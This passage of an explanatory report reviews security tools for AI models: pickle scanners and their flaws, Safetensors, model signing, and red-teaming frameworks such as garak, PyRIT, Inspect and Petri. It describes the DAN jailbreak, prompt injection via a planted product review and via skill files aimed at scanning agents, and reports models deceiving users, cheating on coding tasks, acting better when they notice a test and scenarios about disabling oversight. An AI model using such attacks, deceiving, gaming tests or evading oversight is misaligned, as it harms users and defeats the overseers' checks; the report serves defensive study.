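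ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous, and picklescan combines a denylist with a list of safe functions. A complete denylist would have to include every function that can run a command, directly or through another function, in Python's standard library and in any package the victim might have installed. New releases of Python or these packages can add more such functions. As with the rare bugs in Anderson's model, an attacker needs only one function that the maintainers missed.

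With an allowlist, a tool accepts only functions that someone has judged safe, so an unfamiliar function causes a false alarm instead of a missed attack. PyTorch's restricted loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 (15.4%), the restricted loader would have refused at least one model. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

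Refusals like these put pressure on library maintainers. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched off the restricted loader so that their models would load, which left their users dependent on scanners again. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) warns that allowlists that are too strict slow developers down and encourage them to disable security controls. JFrog prefers a denylist that a dedicated research team keeps up to date, and it sells one. The flair case supports JFrog's warning, but not its confidence that researchers will find the gaps in a denylist before attackers do.

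Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyses each library's source code to create a separate allowlist for it. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a Safetensors file consists of a short prefix, a header in JSON (a simple text format), and the raw numbers. A header entry might state that `layer1.weight` is a 4,096-by-4,096 table of 16-bit numbers stored in the first 33,554,432 bytes of the data. The loader reads those bytes and labels them with that name. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so nobody has to work out which functions to forbid.

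An inspector judging whether a Safetensors file is safe to load can concentrate on the loader, which has to check that the header is well formed and that the stated sizes match the data. The inspection doesn't grow whenever someone adds a function to Python. The loader can still contain ordinary bugs, such as the kind of unchecked length that caused Heartbleed.

In 2023, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to look for such bugs. Its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) records that two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March, a total of two person-weeks. They had the source code and documentation, and tested the library by analysing its code and by running it. One appendix discusses polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format. They are a risk because one program might read such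 a file as plain numbers while another treats it as executable. Another appendix reviews the fixes made in response to the audit.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the audit's three sponsors could now move towards using the format by default. The sponsors had an interest in that result, but they published the full report, so others could check what the consultants had examined. Two person-weeks would be very little time to audit a large program, but it is more reassuring for Safetensors, which Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes as "intentionally simple". The audit covers the library only as it was in March 2023. Since April 2026 the project has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so its maintenance no longer depends on one company.

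### Flaws that outsiders found in the scanners

Picklescan has had far more outside inspection than most of the tools discussed so far. On 29 June 2025, JFrog told its maintainers about three flaws, each of which could make it miss malicious code or understate the danger. The maintainers fixed all three on 2 September, and JFrog waited another three months before publishing the details. It described what attackers could do with the flaws but reported no attacks that had used them.

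The company Promptfoo found more flaws while building its own scanner, ModelAudit. Chhabria says in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* that Promptfoo filed three security advisories about picklescan and four about fickling, another open-source scanner. The table gives severity on the standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Scanner | Finder | Severity | Reported | Fix or publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | JFrog | 9.3 for each of three flaws | 29 June 2025 | Fixed 2 September 2025, in version 0.0.31 |
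| picklescan | Promptfoo | 10.0, 9.8 and 9.8 | No date given | Fixed; advisories published 3 March 2026 |
| fickling | Promptfoo | 8.6 for one of four flaws; no score given for the others | No date given | Fixed; three of the fixes are in versions 0.1.7, 0.1.8 and 0.1.9 |

Chhabria says that the maintainers of both tools fixed the flaws quickly, but his account does not show how quickly because it omits the dates on which Promptfoo reported them. JFrog and Promptfoo, which found the flaws, both had something to gain, since JFrog sells model scanning and Promptfoo offers a hosted version of ModelAudit alongside the free one. But the maintainers' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. Trail of Bits, the firm that audited Safetensors, makes fickling and fixed the flaws in it.

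Six of Promptfoo's seven findings resulted from gaps in a scanner's list, as one would expect if denylists are hard to complete and fixing one gap doesn't reveal the next. By Chhabria's count, picklescan had more than 60 published advisories and fickling had 12. The security firm Sonatype found four of picklescan's flaws in 2025. That December, two researchers, one of them at Tsinghua University, received credit for another, which is rated moderate in OSV (2025), a public vulnerability database.

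None of Promptfoo's advisories concerned ModelScan, but this is weak evidence of ModelScan's quality because Chhabria doesn't say how thoroughly Promptfoo examined it. Webster's *ModelAudit vs ModelScan* describes a test of both tools on 11 files, in which ModelAudit reported 16 issues and ModelScan reported three. Promptfoo chose the files, and three were configuration files, which ModelScan doesn't scan, so the difference partly reflects which file types each tool covers rather than how well it detects malicious pickles.

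ModelAudit relies more on an allowlist, and Promptfoo spent several rounds removing false alarms before releasing the tool under the MIT licence. Promptfoo reports no false alarms in a final test of 100 models. Even if those models were a random sample, a tool with a 3% false positive rate would raise no false alarms in such a test about one time in 20, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Some of the detections that Chhabria counts as correct are also doubtful. For example, ModelAudit rated a Tagalog language model critical because its file contains a pattern that attacks also use, but Chhabria does not describe anything harmful that the file does.

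### The scanners on the same files

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three existing scanners and one of their own on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. Each scanner's error rates cover only the files it managed to process.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
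| fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Picklescan's perfect detection rate needs a qualification because picklescan, ModelScan and fickling all failed to scan seven of the malicious files, which came from earlier research on evading scanners. A platform that treats a failed scan as a pass would have accepted all seven. JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason, which would have blocked these files but also some harmless models.

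Fickling has a 99.5% false-alarm rate because its allowlist permits only a few of Python's built-in functions by default, and almost every real model needs others. Picklescan raises fewer false alarms, but they are still a serious problem when malicious files are rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, picklescan would raise about 287 false alarms for each real detection.

Visitors to Hugging Face see many such warnings. Qin and colleagues collected the site's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories. The site had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe", about a third in total. They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Kellas and colleagues investigated a similar warning on a flair model with over a million downloads. They concluded that the model was harmless, but only after reviewing the file's operations and flair's source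 code. Few users would do this, and most will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

To reduce false alarms, DITTO records how a file uses each suspicious function, and a language model then checks whether that use is normal for rebuilding a model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. Accuracy depends on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

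Using a language model also exposes the scanner to prompt injection. DITTO detected the attack in the one such case that Qin and colleagues describe, but they call their tests preliminary. They built both the scanner and the benchmark, so independent researchers still need to test DITTO on other files.

### How many models still use pickle

Qin and colleagues also made the newest measurement, which covered 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle models in 929 of them (9.3%). OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers.

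Kellas and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, 44.9%, for March 2025, but their sample included every repository with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, whatever its age. The difference between the two figures suggests that developers of new models mostly choose other formats, but it does not show that pickle's share of popular models has fallen by four fifths. Old models remain popular for years, and in March 2025, 21% of popular repositories offered models only in pickle format.

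The share of all models that use Safetensors is harder to establish. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found the format among the most common library labels in a snapshot of 2.94 million public models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found it slightly more common in the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models than in the least downloaded 80%. Neither paper gives an overall percentage.

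The number of repositories with a Safetensors file overstates how far users have moved away from pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of adoptions came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, and that 98.7% of the repositories that used it kept their old PyTorch files. Anyone who loads the old file is as exposed as before. In Kellas and colleagues' data, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, compared with more than 400 million for those with only pickle, but these totals do not show which file people loaded.

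TechHQ's *Hugging Face Safetensors vulnerable to supply chain attacks* reports a warning from the security firm HiddenLayer that an attacker could compromise the Safetensors conversion service and affect millions of users. The Safetensors format would not protect them, because an attacker can change a model's numbers and still save them in a valid file.

### Code beside the weights, and signed models

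A safe weight file may also come with unsafe code. Some models need their own Python programs, which their publishers put in the same repository. The `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library lets users decide whether to run these programs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes this setting and PyTorch's restricted loader as acknowledgements of the risk, but says compatibility problems have kept adoption low. If a model doesn't work without its code, its users have little choice but to trust the publisher.

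Model signing helps users confirm who published a model. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key. Users compute the hash again and check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one number in the model since signing, the check fails. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed record during training, including the datasets, the training environment and the hashes.

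A valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious pickle. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors changes its bytes, so the copy needs a new signature. If the conversion service signs the copy instead of the publisher, users must again trust the service. Records of a model's origins are also often incomplete. Erfan and colleagues generated such records from public information for 97,940 models, and only 39% listed a dataset.

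### When a shared scanner is wrong

JFrog calls the widespread reliance on picklescan a "single point of failure". If picklescan misses a malicious file, every platform that depends on it may miss the same file. An attacker can also download the scanner and test a file privately before uploading it. A wrong "safe" label may be worse than no label, because it could lead a cautious user to load the file. Even after an update fixes picklescan, a file it wrongly passed keeps its label until the platform scans it again.

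If picklescan's list of suspicious functions includes a harmless one, developers whose models need that function get false warnings on every platform that uses the tool. They can ask the maintainers to change the list, but a more permissive list may let an attack through.

"Single point of failure" is something of an exaggeration for Hugging Face itself, because the site also shows results from JFrog, Protect AI and the antivirus services ClamAV and VirusTotal. As with LlamaFirewall's guardrails, however, the scanners' failures can overlap. Picklescan, ModelScan and fickling failed on the same seven files in Qin and colleagues' test. Chhabria describes a demonstration file, in a less common format, that none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged. Picklescan and ModelScan didn't support the format, and the others found no problem.

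There is also a case for concentrating on one scanner. Because so many people depend on picklescan, security firms and university researchers have had good reason to inspect it, and the maintainers' fixes are free to every user. If each platform had written its own private scanner, each would probably have gaps too, with fewer people looking for them. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in picklescan that the maintainers then fixed, but we don't know how many operators installed version 0.0.31.

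Organisations can also avoid depending on pickle scanners by refusing to load pickle files. JFrog recommends working only with formats such as Safetensors, even though it sells scanning. Such a rule would have blocked the pickle files in 9.3% of the popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues examined, although some of those repositories may also have offered the same model in a safer format.

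## Shared tools for testing models: garak, PyRIT, Inspect and Petri

A model whose file passes every scan can still follow an attacker's instructions once it is running. To find that weakness, a tester has to send the model attacks and judge its answers, and several organisations have published software that does this thousands of times. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval among the most widely adopted tools. These tools give the operator a score but don't protect the system directly, and the score is useful only if it is accurate and somebody acts on it.

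### From prompt to score

The 2024 paper that introduced Nvidia's *garak* compares the tool with Nmap, a program that security engineers use to explore computer networks. Nmap sends packets to a network and analyses what comes back, and garak does the same with prompts and a language model. The operator connects garak to a target, which can be a bare model or a finished chatbot. A probe supplies the prompts, and an optional component called a buff can alter them before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them. A detector then checks each response for signs that the attack worked, and these results give the attack success rate.

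One family of probes uses the "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") jailbreak, in which the user tells the model to play a character without rules. A model that complies often includes the character's name in its answer, so a detector can search for the name. This search is fast and anyone can read its rule, but it doesn't check whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

By December 2025, garak had 33 categories of probe, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its detectors were trained models. A fixed library of probes makes it easy to compare models. For example, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used 35 variants of garak's probes to compare ordinary models with models that reason before they answer, testing 210 combinations of model and probe.

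PyRIT relies more on language models. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a target will write a program that secretly records keystrokes. The tester gives this goal to an attacking model, which writes an opening message. After the target replies, a judging model decides whether the attack has succeeded. If it hasn't, the attacking model reads the reply and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a limit. The judge can return a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, or a number between 0 and 1.

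Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by the time the paper *PyRIT* (2024) appeared. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how the team used the tool to move from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation. Repeating a prompt is useful because a model may refuse it once and comply a minute later. Running it many times lets testers estimate how likely a failure is.

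### Wrong verdicts

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024) tests the same four models with garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard. The table shows the jailbreak success rates each tool reported.

| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
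| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45% | 47% | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.7% | 10% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

GPT-4o's rate ranges from 7.8% to 55% depending on the tool. The tools sent different prompts, so the rates could differ, but the ranking of the models also changes. Command R looks like the weakest model in three of the tests and nearly the strongest in PyRIT's. A company choosing between GPT-4o and Llama 3 would find Llama 3 safer by 16 percentage points if it used garak, but GPT-4o safer by about two points if it used Giskard.

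An overall score can hide even more. Of the 3,947 prompts that garak sent, 2,852 were designed to elicit biased or offensive text, and GPT-4o resisted most of these. If every prompt counts equally, garak's overall success rate against GPT-4o is about 24%, less than half its rate for jailbreaks.

Brokman and colleagues also labelled more than a thousand responses by hand to check the tools' verdicts. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. Some mistakes were crude. One detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal in a response where the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another searched for the name "ANTI-DAN" followed by a colon and missed a response that left out the colon.

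The language models that served as judges made subtler errors. In one conversation, the target's response contained both a refusal and advice on hiding one's digital tracks. The judge identified the advice as harmful but passed the response because it also contained a refusal. Giskard made the opposite mistake when its judge failed a good refusal to help with hacking. Giskard uses a language model to write the requirements for a good answer, and that model had invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems.

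The study covers versions from late 2024, and developers have changed all these tools since. It found the judges in PyRIT and Giskard more reliable than simple word searches, but some of the smallest margins of error it reports look like misprints. One is 0.1% for a set of 20 conversations, where a single wrong verdict would be 5%.

Wrong verdicts distort low success rates most. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $r$ the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The tool then reports

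$$R = rp + f(1-p)$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a true rate of 60% is measured as 58%, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 14%. The same judge is therefore accurate enough for most purposes when testing a weak model, but badly misleading for a well-defended one. An operator can estimate $r$ and $f$ by labelling a few hundred responses by hand, then correct the score with $p = (R-f)/(r-f)$. Garak users have to open the log file to do this, because the summary web page doesn't show individual failures.

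Newer judges still disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges differed by about 30% on the attack success rate for each of two models, and Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Results were more favourable in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), where the researchers agreed with an automatic judge on 91% of verdicts about whether an answer was unsafe and 79% about whether a model had refused a harmless request. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones was probably higher.

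Agents pose a further problem, because an agent can claim to have leaked a secret without doing so, or leak one without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks what happened in the application. In one of its 46 scenarios, an attacker posts a product review in an online shop to trick a customer's shopping agent into emailing the customer's order details to a seller. A separate program then searches the outgoing mail for the real data. This check also helps interpret tests that find nothing, which may mean that the agent resisted or that the attack never reached it. Zhou and colleagues have connected PyRIT and three other tools to GreyZone, but their first case studies cover only Promptfoo.

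### How a bounty finding becomes a shared probe

Probe libraries need updating as attackers invent new techniques. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, gets its material from a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. In the week of 23 March 2026, it released a scanner, built on garak, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

0DIN's *The AI security community needs better tools. Here's ours* describes how a researcher's discovery becomes a test. The researcher finds a way to manipulate a model, documents it and submits the report. 0DIN's staff review the report, place it in their classification of jailbreaks and, where appropriate, turn it into a probe. Anyone with the scanner can then run the probe against other models and rerun it after each change to their own system. The researcher receives credit and payment.

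Most bounty probes have not yet completed this route. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the free release contained 179 community probes in 35 families and six probes from the bounty programme, including Hex Recipe Book and Chemical Compiler Debug. Paying customers can use nearly 500 bounty probes that 0DIN has not yet disclosed. Later that week, 0DIN announced another 19 unpublished techniques and offered free scan consultations.

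The usual reason to hold back an attack is to give the developer time to fix the fault. That reason is strong here because a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and if 0DIN published a probe on the day it arrived, anyone could use it against all of them. The subscriptions probably also help pay the bounties, and without bounties there would be fewer findings to publish.

On the other hand, an operator with only the free probes is testing against older attacks and may take a good result as a sign of safety. Selling early access also weakens the case for secrecy, because each additional customer could misuse or leak an attack. 0DIN did limit one free trial that includes undisclosed probes to invited users. But neither announcement sets a deadline for publication, and a company that sells advance notice has a financial reason to keep the notice period long. Mozilla argues that locking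 its tools away would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker", and the same argument supports publishing the probes.

A reasonable compromise would be for 0DIN to give developers a fixed period, say 90 days, and then publish the probes whether or not the fixes were finished. Outsiders currently can't see how long 0DIN has withheld probes or which developers have responded. Mozilla says the six published techniques worked on production systems "before we closed the loop", but does not list the systems or the repairs. An operator who finds that one of these techniques still works can add a guardrail or switch to another model, but only the model's developer can retrain it.

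### Why the false positive rate matters

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, called A.I.G in the opening section, shows that a tool can score well on a benchmark and still produce an unmanageable number of alerts. Among other jobs, it examines skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that agents load. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes how the tool's scanning agent collects context, audits the code and then reviews its own candidate findings. During the audit, the agent compares the skill's description with what the code does. The public skill hub clawhub.ai runs AI-Infra-Guard on submissions along with two other scanners.

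The operator chooses the language model that makes these judgements. On SkillTrustBench, Tencent's public set of 5,520 labelled skills, the false positive rate ranges from 1.20% to 18.67% depending on that choice, according to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard*. At the higher rate, the scanner flags nearly one clean skill in five. The article misreads this as nearly one alert in five being wasted, but the wasted share can be much higher when most skills are clean.

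Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills, 100 of which are malicious, and the scanner catches 90 of those. The last two numbers are assumptions.

| | False positive rate of 1.20% | False positive rate of 18.67% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean skills flagged | 119 | 1,848 |
| Total alerts | 209 | 1,938 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 43% | 4.6% |

With the worse model, the company's staff would have to read about 21 alerts for each malicious skill they found. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items is malicious, the share of alerts that are right is

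$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $r$ is the share of malicious items the scanner catches and $f$ is its false positive rate. For half the alerts in this example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, below the best figure on Tencent's leaderboard.

A benchmark can hide the problem because it contains so many attacks. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that SkillTrustBench contains 2,863 malicious skills, 1,014 suspicious ones and 1,643 safe ones. Without the suspicious ones, a scanner that caught 90% of the malicious skills and flagged 18.67% of the safe ones would be right in 89% of its alerts, compared with under 5% in the company's collection. Error rates carry over from a test to daily use much better than the share of correct alerts does, although they too may change if real skills differ from those in the test.

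*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) explains that Tencent drew its test cases from 62,652 skills it had collected from online marketplaces. If 1% of a collection of this size were malicious, the better model would raise about 740 false alarms and the worse one about 11,600. Reviewing 11,600 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person more than 1,900 hours, or about a year of work.

Tencent built both the scanner and the benchmark, but others can use the benchmark. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 95.05% of the bad skills in the full set, with a false positive rate of 7.06%. At those rates, about 12% of alerts would be correct in the company's collection.

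AI-Infra-Guard is also exposed to the attacks it looks for, since a malicious skill can contain instructions addressed to the scanning agent. In version 4.1.9, its developers started putting each file's text in a marked block and telling the agent to treat the block as data. They told Help Net Security that this is a mitigation and that they don't claim it is unbreakable.

### Inspect as common equipment

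garak's probes and AI-Infra-Guard's checks are finished tests. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024, is a framework for building tests and running them on any model. *BenchMarker* (2026) explains its three parts. The task holds the data, such as a set of questions. The solver is the system that attempts them, which can be a bare model or an agent with tools. The scorer decides whether each attempt succeeded. Because the parts are separate, a laboratory can run another laboratory's task on its own model, and an outsider who distrusts a scorer can replace it and score the attempts again. Inspect also keeps detailed logs.

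The best evidence that Inspect is useful to others is that competent groups have replaced their own software with it. AISI reports that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, retired its internal framework and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. AISI supplied both examples, but the statement about METR comes from a member of METR's technical staff. According to AISI, Inspect had over 50 contributors in 2024, including other governments' institutes and frontier laboratories. By June 2026 it had more than 240.

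A companion collection, Inspect Evals, had grown to more than 200 ready-made tests by then. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they ran it for its first eight months. Volunteers joined five-week groups of five to ten engineers under a project manager. Each volunteer took a published test, wrote a plan, rebuilt the test in Inspect and had another volunteer check it. The maintainers then ran a leading model on part of the test. If the result differed from the published one by more than 5%, they investigated.

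Such differences were fairly common. Often the original researchers had not published the exact model settings, and some of the original code had bugs. The outsiders who rebuilt the tests therefore also inspected them, which seldom happens when a laboratory just quotes a benchmark score. Abbas and colleagues don't count the bugs or record how many of the original researchers fixed theirs.

The 5% check is weaker than it sounds, because volunteers often had to limit it to $100 of computing or to 10% to 20% of the questions. Take a model that answers half of a 500-question test correctly. On a random tenth of the questions, its score has a standard error of

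$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7 \text{ points}$$

An exact copy of the test would then differ from the published score by more than five points nearly half the time, and a copy with a moderate bug could easily pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

They also recommend a better method for comparing two models, which matters when laboratories publish scores for each other's products. Suppose that model A answers 120 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 110. If the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 5 points with a margin of about 10, so it could be chance. But both models answered the same questions. The analyst can take the difference $d_i$ on each question and compute

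$$SE = \frac{SD(d_i)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If A alone was right on 12 questions and B alone on two, the margin of error shrinks to 3.6 points, and the difference is probably real. Inspect's logs include the results for each question, which are required for this calculation.

Abbas and colleagues themselves point out that wide reuse has drawbacks. An error in a shared test can spread to everyone who runs it, and if all laboratories use the same collection, they may all overlook whatever it doesn't cover. BenchMarker, a tool built with Inspect, offers one remedy by looking for faults in multiple-choice benchmarks, such as badly written questions and questions whose answers a model can guess from the options.

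### Petri and rival laboratories

Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect. Most of the tools so far test whether an attacker can make a model misbehave. Petri also looks for misbehaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to a user or disabling a monitoring system.

To test a model with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. In one example, the target model is a clinical support system that finds a memo revealing that hospital administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The target also has access to a file that controls its oversight. A language model called the auditor plays the administrator, invents the patient files and simulates the target's tools. The auditor can roll back an unproductive line of conversation and try another. A judging model then reads the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions,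 including deception of the user and self-preservation.

Anthropic ran the first 111 seeds on 14 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges, in all 25 pairings, so each target received 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning.

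A company that ranks its own model first invites suspicion, and Anthropic's data show that scores can depend on which company made the judge. As a judge, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did, but it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. Anthropic had also tuned the judging prompt for Claude Opus 4.1. Even a single judge is not entirely consistent, since two scorings of the same transcripts by the same model typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Averaging over several judges reduces these problems, and because the code is public, Google or xAI can run Petri with judges they choose.

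AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a pre-release version of Petri, and later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares methods of finding hidden behaviour in models, used 106 of Petri's default seeds. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started from the 181 seeds in Petri's second version and dropped 32 that did not suit its purpose, some because they triggered content filters.

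*Distill to Detect* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, also found that Petri under-reported odd preferences planted in a model, because its default seeds and judge look for misaligned behaviour in general. The researchers wrote new seeds and a new scoring procedure and kept the rest of the tool. They could do this because Petri is open source, whereas users of a closed service would have had to wait for the supplier to make the changes.

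*ANCHOR* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, reports a larger discrepancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR on a scale of harm and risk. ANCHOR tests working command-line agents that carry out real actions, whereas Petri's auditor simulated the target's tools. ANCHOR also uses an auditor model trained for the job. Its developers had an obvious interest in the result. The two tools also measure somewhat different things, because Anthropic discouraged Petri's auditor from pressing the target into behaviour that matters only if it arises by itself. A low Petri score is still poor evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

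The most persistent problem is that models can notice they are in a test and behave better. Petri's first auditor left plenty of clues, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which targets remarked on being tested. They also made some of the opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that the targets missed them.

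*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested how well Petri's coding audits pass for real use. The audits' score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the older results for cheating, but it provides little evidence about other behaviour.

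In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help others see Petri's results as neutral. An add-on called Dish, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs audits inside the real coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which partly answers ANCHOR's criticism of simulated tools. The founder of Meridian Labs also created Inspect, so the field's two most prominent shared frameworks now depend heavily on one small organisation, though it is separate from the companies whose models they test.

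Petri's maintainers are still fixing bugs in it. According to Meridian Labs' change log, runs in earlier versions crashed if the judging model refused to score a transcript. Judging models are presumably most likely to refuse the most disturbing transcripts, so the crashes may have removed some of the worst results from users' data. Petri now keeps the transcript and records the refusal. Other fixes dealt with tool definitions that Google's and xAI's models rejected. The log has no record of who found these bugs.

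Cases in which a shared tool changed a model before release are harder to find. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Microsoft used PyRIT in red-teaming its Phi-3 models for release, so both companies had results early enough to act on. But using a tool before release doesn't by itself show that its findings changed anything, and Anthropic mentions no finding that led it to retrain or delay a model in its account of the handover. Newer models do score better on Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 cooperated with misuse about half as much as earlier Claude models. Developers were working on misuse anyway, so it would take more evidence to credit Petri with the improvement.

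### Training on published tests

If developers do act on the results, they may make the test less informative. A developer can collect every published probe, write a good refusal for each and train the model on them. Nvidia's Model Risk Bench offers tests and training methods in one package. This training protects users from known attacks, but it makes the score a worse guide to how the model will handle unknown ones. If training cuts the success rate of 0DIN's six published bounty probes from 60% to 2%, an undisclosed technique might still succeed 60% of the time.

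Even after developers have trained on a published probe, an operator can still run it after every update to check that an old weakness hasn't returned, much as programmers keep a test for each bug they fix. But the probe becomes less reliable for comparing models, because a model trained on it will look safer than one that wasn't. The gap between published and new prompts in Young's experiment fits this pattern, although Young couldn't tell whether developers had trained on the published prompts.

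Abbas and colleagues call the leakage of tests into training data a persistent challenge. They propose a centralised, trusted protocol for maintaining private test sets and giving researchers access to them. But outsiders can't inspect private tests. Brokman and colleagues found so many wrong verdicts because they could read the tools' prompts, rules and responses. A secret test with a judge as poor as garak's worst would have kept producing wrong scores unnoticed.

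Some researchers instead write new tests each time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the Petri seeds are instructions for the auditor to invent a new scenario for each known failure rather than reuse a familiar template. A model that had only learned the standard jailbreaks would probably fail such a test. However, the scenarios may be less varied than they appear, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and judged them all.

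OpenAI went further by training an attacking model through self-play. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the model competed against other models, so that it could look for new attacks as its targets changed. A fixed library such as garak's changes only when someone writes new probes. OpenAI's model had a higher average success rate than human testers, although, according to the paper, people may find kinds of attack that it misses. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

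0DIN could measure how much less useful a test becomes once it is published. It could pick 100 of its undisclosed probes, publish a random half and run all 100 on each company's next models. If the success rate fell much more for the published probes than for the withheld ones, the difference would show how much developers had tailored their models to those specific tests.

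## Attacks delivered through shared AI tools

Operators can install garak, Inspect or LlamaFirewall with a single command that downloads the latest version from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. If an attacker publishes a malicious version there, its code can run on every machine that installs it. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they trust, and it doesn't require a flaw in the tool's own code.

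The backdoor in XZ, a compression library included in most versions of Linux, is a well-known example. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the library for more than two years and became a trusted maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release with hidden code that could let an attacker into some systems through the program administrators use to log in remotely. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed that part.

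The attackers of 2026 didn't spend years earning trust. They stole credentials from maintainers who already had it.

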